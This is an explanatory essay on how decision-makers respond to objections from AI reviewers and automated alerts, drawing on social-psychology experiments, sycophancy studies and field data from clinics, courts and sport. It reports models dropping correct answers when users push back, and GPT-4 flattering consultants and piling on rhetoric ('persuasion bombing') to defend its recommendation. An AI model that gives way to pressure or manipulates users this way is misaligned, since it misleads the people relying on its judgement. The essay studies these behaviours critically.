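Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion, and both left people less persuaded than the general warning did. Telling members that "AI can be biased" is therefore likely to do less damage than a rumour about whose side the reviewer is on. In Eagly's terms, suspicion of knowledge bias accounted for most of the effect, and the facts about Altman, which hinted at the developer's motives, added little. But the second warning was already partisan, so a motive might matter more to people who had no other reason for suspicion.

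DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare the transcripts. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and did not become more dismissive. This counts against treating effort as a sign that dissent is working, because these people also changed their minds less. The result resembles Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate led people to produce more thoughts in defence of their existing position. Even so, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the strongest warning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people disregard a machine once they think it is partisan.

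An AI reviewer's objections may deserve extra weight when its vendor benefits from agreement. In the sycophancy experiments, people consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them, so a vendor who wants happy users has a reason to make its system agreeable. An objection from such a system goes against the vendor's interest, much as the criminal's call for stronger law enforcement went against the criminal's own. But the same people thought the chatbots that challenged them were the biased ones, so they were not reasoning this way. The argument also does not apply to a product sold for its ability to find faults.

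No participants in these experiments were told that an employer had installed the system to watch them or that lawyers wanted a record. Suspicion of an employer may well do more harm than suspicion of a political party, since an employer can act on what the system reports.

### Who gets the blame

The person who hears an objection also has interests. If she overrules the reviewer and the purchase fails, the reviewer's objections are on record, but if she follows it and drops a good purchase, nobody may ever find out. Experiments on medical negligence show how other people judge such choices.

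In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of the jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed.

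The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so the additional blame was for overruling a correct machine. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew that the machine was fallible. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were also told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Publishing an AI reviewer's error rates could therefore make it safer for managers to disagree with it, and help them decide when to.

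Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault for missing the bleeding after reading the scan once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors valued the extra reading or the independence of the first. Either way, an executive who writes down her own assessment before she sees the objection, and reconsiders it afterwards, would probably find it easier to defend herself. She would also be more likely to notice something new, although a second look done only for the record may achieve nothing.

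#### Following a machine that was wrong

The radiology experiments tested only missed problems. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) also examined what happens to doctors who follow an AI system's advice and harm a patient. Legal scholars had argued that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

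All participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| What the doctor did | American public | German public | German physicians |
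|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, whether the doctor accepted it made no meaningful difference. This contrast was clear among the public in both countries but weaker and not reliable among the physicians.

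If people judge business decisions similarly, an executive risks more by overruling a system that recommends normal practice than by overruling an unusual objection. The AI reviewer's third objection cited the firm the members had turned down in the spring, which made approval harder to defend because it would depart from their own practice.

#### Agreement without persuasion

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, thinks that radiologists now have too much reason to avoid disagreeing with AI. This leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients. Radiologists were already worried about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half named lawsuits as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images.

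Fear of blame could lead an executive to accept objections that are probably wrong. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for overruling a correct objection as for accepting a wrong one. To minimise her expected blame, she should accept any objection with more than a 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, chance of being right. She would therefore accept every objection from the less precise of the two systems described earlier, which is right 23 per cent of the time, and so reverse 270 sound decisions to correct 80 errors. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful to the company, the company would be better off without the system.

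Her record would show that she deferred every time, though the objections might never have changed her mind. Deferring without being persuaded is compliance, which fits none of the three views because they all concern what people think of an objection. Compliance also makes persistence hard to interpret. Each repeated objection adds an entry to the file, so a manager who gives way after the third may seem to have been persuaded by a consistent dissenter when she is only protecting herself. To tell persuasion from self-protection, researchers would have to ask for her estimate privately or vary whether anyone else will see the objections.

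If a legal department wants the system there to create a record, members who know this can discount its objections, but the record also makes it riskier for them to act on their own judgement. They might then drop the purchase without considering whether the sales forecast was sound.

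## What counts as consistency in an AI system

The influence that Moscovici and Nemeth described depends on consistency. Fear of blame, by contrast, can make a manager give way to any objection, even one from an erratic source. An AI reviewer can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another, which makes it harder to say whether it meets the consistency condition.

| What stays the same | Example | In the human experiments |
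|---|---|---|
| The answer, when somebody disputes it | The reviewer keeps its objection after the finance director replies | Confederates had orders to hold firm, so researchers seldom varied this separately |
| The answer, when somebody asks again from scratch | The reviewer reaches the same objection from the same papers, with no record of the first one | Impossible to vary, because people remember what they answered |
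| The principle, from case to case | The reviewer objects to every purchase that depends on unprecedented growth | Nemeth varied this in the experiment with bright and dim slides |
| The answer, across several dissenters | Three AI reviewers all object | Moscovici kept this constant |

In the 1969 experiment, as Butera and colleagues point out, the two confederates always agreed with each other, and only their consistency over time varied. Each new blue slide repeated the question and gave them another chance to give in to the four people who disagreed. Confederates who said "green" 36 times therefore seemed both sure of their answer and unmoved by opposition. These two qualities can occur separately in software, since a language model may give the same answer on a hundred fresh runs but drop it as soon as a user objects.

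### Giving way

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with its user, for instance by dropping a correct answer when challenged. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions and had a scripted user push an answer three times. Where a question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often models that had not agreed with the user at the start agreed by the end, with their reasoning modes switched off.

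| What the user insisted on | Models that ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A false answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models deferred to a confident user in 35.5 per cent of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5 per cent when they could. They deferred mostly because they had no reliable answer of their own.

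A sales forecast is more like the hard puzzles than the facts, because checking it means combining many pieces of evidence. The finance director's wish to buy the firm also somewhat resembles a personal choice. But Yang's team did not test business decisions or give the models standing instructions like those a company would write for its reviewer, so the reviewer's rate could be quite different.

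Eighty-four per cent of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared after the first push. A reviewer that keeps its objection through one rebuttal will therefore probably keep it through the next two, and its third objection gives the committee little information beyond the second.

More reasoning helped a great deal with puzzles and equations; when Yang's team retested two of the models at maximum reasoning, neither accepted any wrong answers. The extra reasoning helped less with personal choices, where Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2 to 25.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) likewise found that a built-in reasoning mode makes models harder to persuade, while asking an ordinary model to think step by step helps only slightly. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), instructing Alibaba's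 Qwen not to be sycophantic also helped, raising its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points when the user held a false belief.

The choice of model also matters. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models acting as doctors. Patients who simply persisted got their way in 35.4 per cent of encounters, about as often as those who appealed to fear or told anecdotes. Success depended much more on the model than on the tactic. A company therefore can't assume its reviewer will behave like the average model, and would have to test it on the kind of decisions it reviews.

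A test of consistency should include well-argued rebuttals, since a finance director could produce one in a minute with a chatbot. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions in three forms. Performance fell by 34 per cent when another model's faulty justification accompanied the suggestion, and by 11 and 7 per cent with the other two forms.

But a reviewer that never gave way would be no use when the finance director was right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both whether models resist misleading arguments and whether they accept valid corrections. The evidence on corrections is mixed. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that contained no new answer made models abandon correct answers but not fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result depends on how much a model may write before it answers. If it has room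 to reason, even an uninformative challenge can prompt it to correct itself. This is a good reason to have the reviewer work through a rebuttal at length before it replies, even if the committee sees only the conclusion.

### Arguing harder

A model can also hold its position without reconsidering it. Kate Kellogg, a management professor at MIT, and colleagues reported this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study described by Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies to 72 consultants who tried to check its answers. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which is probably the larger group that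 the 72 came from.)

When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. Kellogg's team calls this "persuasion bombing".

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 did nothing wrong by standing by its choice. Its flattery was still a fault, because flattery is no reason to prefer one brand to another. The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of whether it persuaded anyone. Fortune (2023) reported an experiment at the same firm in which consultants with GPT-4 did about 23 per cent worse than those without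 it on a problem beyond the model's ability. This result would be consistent with GPT-4 being very persuasive, but some of these consultants may have accepted its first answer without challenging it.

GPT-4's stubbornness seems to contradict the evidence on sycophancy, but this may be partly because the models were challenged differently. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which invites more argument, whereas Yang's scripted user supplied another answer to adopt. According to *Not One Belief*, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the wording of the rival answer when the answers are short and factual. If this explanation is right, the finance director could get more argument by asking the reviewer to justify its objection, and a concession by insisting that the forecast is fine. Neither response would depend on whether the forecast was sound, so neither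 would show the commitment to a view that Moscovici thought people respond to.

Newer systems are better at this kind of argument than most people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A company could impose the same limits on its reviewer, so that members are less likely to change their minds because they could not keep up.

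### Three copies are not three witnesses

Suppose the company runs the reviewer three times on the same papers and gets the same objection each time. The repetition is informative, because an objection that appeared in only one run might be an accident. But each run's error has a random part, which differs between runs, and a part that recurs because the same model is processing the same evidence. Averaging the runs shrinks only the random part.

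*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both parts by having 15 models make rough estimates of quantities. After subtracting the average error on each question, the researchers found almost no correlation between separate runs (−0.010 to 0.032). But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Their average errors correlated at 0.827, or about 0.65 on measures that extreme questions distort less.

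If n models are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.65, three models are worth 3 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.3 independent ones. A thousand would be worth only slightly more than 1.5. Copies of a single model share all of its recurring error, so for that part ρ is 1 and three copies are worth exactly one witness.

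Using a second reviewer from another company may reduce shared errors, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, about twice the rate expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Two of the best reviewers may therefore be more likely than two mediocre ones to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, even though they make fewer mistakes overall.

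A human director who objects three times has usually considered new information since his first objection. He may have phoned a former customer of the firm between meetings, and he has heard the finance director's answer and compared it with what he knows. If he still objects, the committee learns that the answer did not satisfy someone who could have accepted it. He may just be stubborn, but his colleagues have probably seen him change his mind before and can judge how likely that is.

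An AI reviewer's persistence could be informative in the same way if rebuttals made it withdraw mistaken objections more often than sound ones. The company could estimate both withdrawal rates by testing the reviewer on past purchases with known outcomes, using the rebuttals that managers made at the time.

### When holding firm backfires

Even well-founded persistence can put people off. Butera and colleagues describe experiments by Gabriel Mugny, published in 1982, in which people read texts from minorities such as ecologists and antimilitarists. Every version took a position equally far from the norm, but the slogans differed. A rigid minority declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while a flexible one was "rather" in favour on some themes.

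Readers considered the flexible and rigid minorities equally consistent, but the flexible minority generally won more open agreement. Their indirect influence was usually about the same. Rigidity did more harm when readers could attribute it to the minority's psychology. *When rigidity does not fail* (Mugny and Papastamou, 1980) examined this condition. In a few experiments, people who saw a rigid minority as dogmatic moved away from its position.

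These results suggest that a company could soften its reviewer's wording without lowering its standards, and lose little. An AI reviewer also risks seeming dogmatic, since repetition by an AI dissenter put off some people in both Lee and Lee's experiment and Chiang's. But flexibility may also be risky for an AI, because people who know that chatbots tend to give way might read a fair concession as sycophancy and stop taking the remaining objection seriously. No experiment has compared rigid and flexible AI dissenters.

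Mugny's theory also implies that the reviewer's style should depend on whom it is trying to influence. He divided the majority into those with power, who set the norms, and the wider population, who live by them. A minority has to refuse to compromise with the powerful, so that others recognise it as an alternative, and be flexible with the population it hopes to win over. On the investment committee, the reviewer might hold firm against the finance director who is sponsoring the purchase and make concessions to the undecided members. When one executive hears the objection and decides alone, the reviewer has nobody else to win over and cannot use Mugny's theory to choose between the two styles.

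### Two reviewers and one purchase

Suppose the firm for sale has yearly sales of £40 million, and the price makes sense only if sales reach £60 million in three years. The firm's best sustained growth has been 9 per cent a year, which would bring sales to about £52 million. One AI reviewer repeats a warning about the forecast. Another applies a rule the committee approved in advance, which is to object when the price depends on more sales than the firm's best past growth and signed contracts can support.

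| What happens | The repeating reviewer | The reviewer with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The committee first discusses the purchase | Warns that the forecast is too optimistic | Objects that the price needs £8 million more in sales than the record supports |
| The finance director produces a signed contract worth £3 million a year | Repeats the warning | Accepts the contract, reduces the gap to £5 million and maintains the objection |
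| A member argues that the two firms' products go well together | Repeats the warning | Agrees, and explains why this does not close the gap |
| The seller cuts the price, so that it needs only £54 million in sales | Repeats the warning | Withdraws the objection |

The repeating reviewer gives the same answer when challenged and on every rerun, but a few lines of code could do that, and members learn nothing from its later warnings. The other reviewer changes its figures, concedes a point and finally withdraws, yet anyone who knew its rule could have predicted each step. Its consistency is like that of the confederates who said "green" or "green-blue" depending on brightness, and it makes concessions much as Mugny's flexible minorities did.

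The rule behind an objection has to predate the purchase. Fortune's article describes GPT-4 as able to justify almost any recommendation, and a model like that could object first and then find a rule to fit. When the reviewer in the original example cites the firm that the committee turned down in the spring, members should check whether the reviewer also objected to other purchases with equally bold forecasts.

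A published rule also has drawbacks. Managers who want a purchase approved will learn to meet it, perhaps by counting a contract as signed when it is only likely. The rule could also narrow the discussion if members spend the meeting on the missing £5 million and nobody reads the main supplier's contract. In Nemeth's memory experiments, a dissenter who mentioned only birds helped people remember tools and furniture. That gives some reason for optimism, although the people in those experiments had no figure to argue over.

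## What decision-makers do when working systems object

Most of the AI dissenters described so far objected during a single session of an experiment. Hospitals, clinics, a child-welfare hotline and two professional sports have used software that contests real decisions every day, and researchers have records of how people responded. Most of this software shows a short warning rather than arguing its case as the AI reviewer does, and some of it only follows fixed rules. But the records show how much people's responses depend on what they must do to set an objection aside, a factor the experiments mostly left out.

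When a system objects, the decision-maker can sometimes proceed just by closing a notice. In other cases, they must write down a reason or have a second person look at the case. A few systems can overrule the decision-maker altogether. These are not AI oversight systems, but they make a useful comparison.

### One hospital, three kinds of objection

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Software there checks outpatient and emergency prescriptions against rules based on drug labels and clinical guidelines. In 2024 it flagged 123,914 prescriptions. The doctor's options depended on the alert level.

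| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the alert was only a reminder | 52,146 | 1% |
| Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and it may have kept the strictest one for its clearest rules. Doctors also responded differently to different types of problem, dropping 68 per cent of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but under 2 per cent of those flagged because the drug did not suit the condition. So the table can't show how many more prescriptions a reminder would stop if it required a reason. It does show that a high success rate does not require persuasion, because at the strictest level doctors had no other way to issue the drug.

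The middle row is harder to interpret. Having to give a reason may make doctors reconsider, or they may revise the prescription because that is less trouble than explaining it. They may also fear blame, since a written reason leaves a record. Doctors who wrote a reason issued the prescription 97 per cent of the time, so few of them seem to have changed their minds while writing, but this figure excludes doctors who reconsidered before writing anything.

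### Notices that people can dismiss

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46 to 96 per cent of these alerts. At the hospital examined in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, about as often as other doctors had 20 years earlier.

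Many of these doctors were right, since ignoring a flag can be rational when most flags are false alarms. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. Suppose doctors override 90 alerts out of 100 and experts agree with 72 of those decisions. Then most of the alerts were useless, but 18 overrides were mistakes. All five studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug effects.

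An accepted alert can be as misleading as an overridden one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who changed an order after an alert later prescribed the original drug again, and it counted these cases as overrides if the same prescription reappeared within 48 hours. The doctors had complied briefly and then returned to their own view, which is the reverse of what Moscovici meant by conversion.

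Requiring a reason for an override doesn't settle what the override means either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, each time choosing a reason from a required list. In 650 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Some may have done what they said, and so looked again because of the alert, while others may have picked the nearest option to close the box. The log records both as rejections, so the override rate cannot show whether anyone thought harder.

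#### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after receiving many of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms that could produce it. One is overload from too much work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

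If overload is the problem, the company can solve it by having the AI reviewer make fewer and better objections. But if desensitisation is the problem, repetition itself reduces attention, so the reviewer's third objection will get less attention than its first. Moscovici expected the opposite, but his participants faced a persistent dissenter for 36 trials, whereas doctors see the same alerts for years.

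*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, argues that frequent alerts move clinicians from careful analysis towards mental shortcuts. If so, constant objections would narrow people's thinking, whereas Nemeth found that human dissenters broadened it. There is little direct evidence for this. The review cites a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, a busy shift could itself lead to more alerts, lower vigilance and more overrides.

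Some quick dismissals result more from timing than from fatigue or disbelief. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with one specific goal and having no interest in an alert about something else. A committee could likewise dismiss an objection that arrives while members are discussing another purchase.

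### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has the most detailed record of a language model objecting to professionals' decisions. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. In early 2025 Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o and checked their notes during each visit. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the officer could leave unread. A red alert opened a box that the officer had to acknowledge but could dismiss without changing anything.

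*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers who either saw warnings from AI Consult or did not. AI Consult also checked the second group's notes without showing that group the results, so the study, unlike most research on drug alerts, recorded how often the same problems remain when nobody sees a warning. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers.

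Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the visit still produced a red alert. At the start, this share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing officers the alerts made almost no difference to it.

Penda then sped up the software, because some alerts had been arriving too late to use. It also appointed colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how their left-in-red rates ranked against their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20 per cent among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who did not.

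Penda changed several things at once, including some of the alerts, so nobody can tell how much the coaching achieved. But GPT-4o had been raising red alerts from the beginning, and most of the improvement came only after colleagues and managers began following up on them. Officers who knew that managers were watching the figure also had a reason to clear alerts whether or not they agreed with them. They could clear some by recording more, because the software had access only to what they typed.

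Doctors who reviewed the notes without knowing which officers had used AI Consult found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among its users. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The alerts were also informative on the whole. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was red, compared with 34 per cent where it was green. But errors in choosing diagnostic tests were about equally common after red and green, so an officer would have been right to give alerts about tests little weight.

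#### The trial without coaching

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it is a better guide to what officers do when they are free to ignore the system.

An expert panel judged 92 per cent of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

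Officers rejected only 232 of the alerts outright, so many of the 716 unjustified responses must have been partial changes. An officer might add a missing test but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. Partial changes resemble the usual tendency to give advice too little weight, and they are a reason to distrust any measure that counts a decision only as changed or unchanged.

Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the result favoured AI Consult, but the difference may have been due to chance. Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The trial also began four days after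 the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the system.

In Penda's early tests, before either study, the software checked a visit only when the patient was about to go to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. An investment committee might likewise find an objection easier to accept before the finance director has praised the purchase to the board.

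### When a second person looks

At the Shanghai hospital, a doctor's written reason went to a pharmacist if one was online. Pharmacists had 30 seconds to respond before the software let the prescription through. They responded in time to 1,089 prescriptions and approved 80 per cent of them, siding with the doctor against the software. When they disapproved, doctors dropped the prescription 63 per cent of the time, although they could still insist by writing another reason. Doctors dropped only 3 per cent of all prescriptions with a written reason. The pharmacists probably opposed the worst prescriptions, but doctors may also take an objection more seriously once a colleague shares it.

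Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the software marked the report for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

A fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether people could tell when the software was mistaken. The county investigated only 66 per cent of the reports marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. People resisted mistaken flags somewhat more than flags in general, but still followed more than half of them.

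The workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the workers had spotted real risk.

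De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Managers who had always relied on an AI reviewer might lack these advantages. The results show that people kept their own judgement, but not that the software's disagreement made them think harder. They may have read the records just as carefully before 2016.

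The county's figures also combine the effects of rules and persuasion. Before the software was introduced, workers investigated 58 per cent of the reports that it would have marked mandatory if its data had been correct. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. Some workers may have believed the score, and others may have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor. The data record only the final decision, so they cannot separate these motives or show how often a supervisor refused.

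The Diplomat (2019) described software in some Chinese courts that compares a judgment with those in similar cases and warns the judge's superiors if it differs greatly, mainly in criminal sentencing. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that such alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. Nemeth would call this convergent thinking. Official guidance still treats AI as an aid and not a replacement for judges' discretion, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*. These accounts give no counts of warnings or changed sentences, so they are weak evidence of how judges respond.

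### When the system can overrule

Since 2006, professional tennis players have been able to challenge a line call at many tournaments. If the call was wrong, Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, overrules it in front of the crowd. The correction stands whether or not the official agrees, but *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that officials' own calls changed anyway.

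Once players could challenge calls, officials became more willing to call close balls "in". Before then, when a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25 per cent of the time. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls for balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls, probably because they are more awkward to correct. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. The evidence is not conclusive, since tournaments adopted the system at different times and for their own reasons. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without the system, the shift was smaller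 and no longer reliable.

Accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not reliably improve or worsen. Officials had changed how readily they called a ball out, without clearly getting better at seeing where it landed. Similarly, if the investment committee approves fewer purchases after the AI reviewer arrives, its members may be judging purchases better, or they may just have become harder to convince. In the second case, they will avoid some bad purchases but also miss some good ones.

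The challenge system in American baseball shows a similar pattern. In 2026 it overturned the umpire's call in 53.6 per cent of the 8,447 player challenges examined in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. Umpires' own calls moved further towards the machine's zone than earlier trends predicted, but umpires distinguished strikes (pitches inside the zone) from balls (pitches outside it) about as well as those trends predicted.

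For one type of pitch, the changeup, the share of pitches outside the zone that umpires wrongly called strikes fell from 41 to 20 per cent. The share inside the zone that they wrongly called balls rose from 13 to 18 per cent. These figures use the zone introduced in 2026 for every season, so part of the change may come from umpires learning the new definition.

*Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reports that since 2024 a system in the Korean league has judged every pitch and relayed the call to the umpire through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it. This leaves no human judgement to influence. Full automation seems to have little support in America. *Inside Baseball* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 47 per cent of fans preferred challenges, 30 per cent human umpires alone and 23 per cent full automation. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges to full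 automation.

### What people do before the system objects

If the system's objections persuade people, the decisions they make before seeing its comments should improve. People who are only obeying a rule can keep deciding as they always have and let the system correct them.

At the Shanghai hospital, doctors seem mostly to have obeyed the software. In April 2024 its pharmacists revised the rules on how much of a nasal spray children aged 3 to 11 should receive. Flags for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Doctors dropped 85 per cent of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, but many don't seem to have learned the new rule, because the total for the year implies that the software was still raising about 1,800 flags a month from June to December. Some of those doctors may have been new to the rule, but many were probably relying on the software to catch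 wrong doses.

Among clinical officers at Penda who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which a first check came up red fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study. It stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among officers who never saw them. This is the best evidence from a working system that objections can change how people decide even when they remain free to disagree. It suggests that officers absorbed the system's standards, or at least learned what to write down to avoid a red result. Either effect is closer to Moscovici's claim than to Nemeth's, although ordinary training could achieve the same.

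In sport, it is harder to attribute officials' better first decisions to persuasion, because they know that a machine may overrule them in public. When the system changed a baseball umpire's call from a ball to a strike, the umpire called more strikes near that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. The adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

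None of these results shows people thinking more broadly, but an infant's visit to a Penda clinic may come close. An officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, which led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound "on any other day". In a log of alerts, this visit would look the same as one in which an officer typed in a missing temperature. AI Consult also checked the notes of officers who never saw its alerts, so Penda could look for more such cases by comparing how often each group found problems that the alerts had not mentioned.
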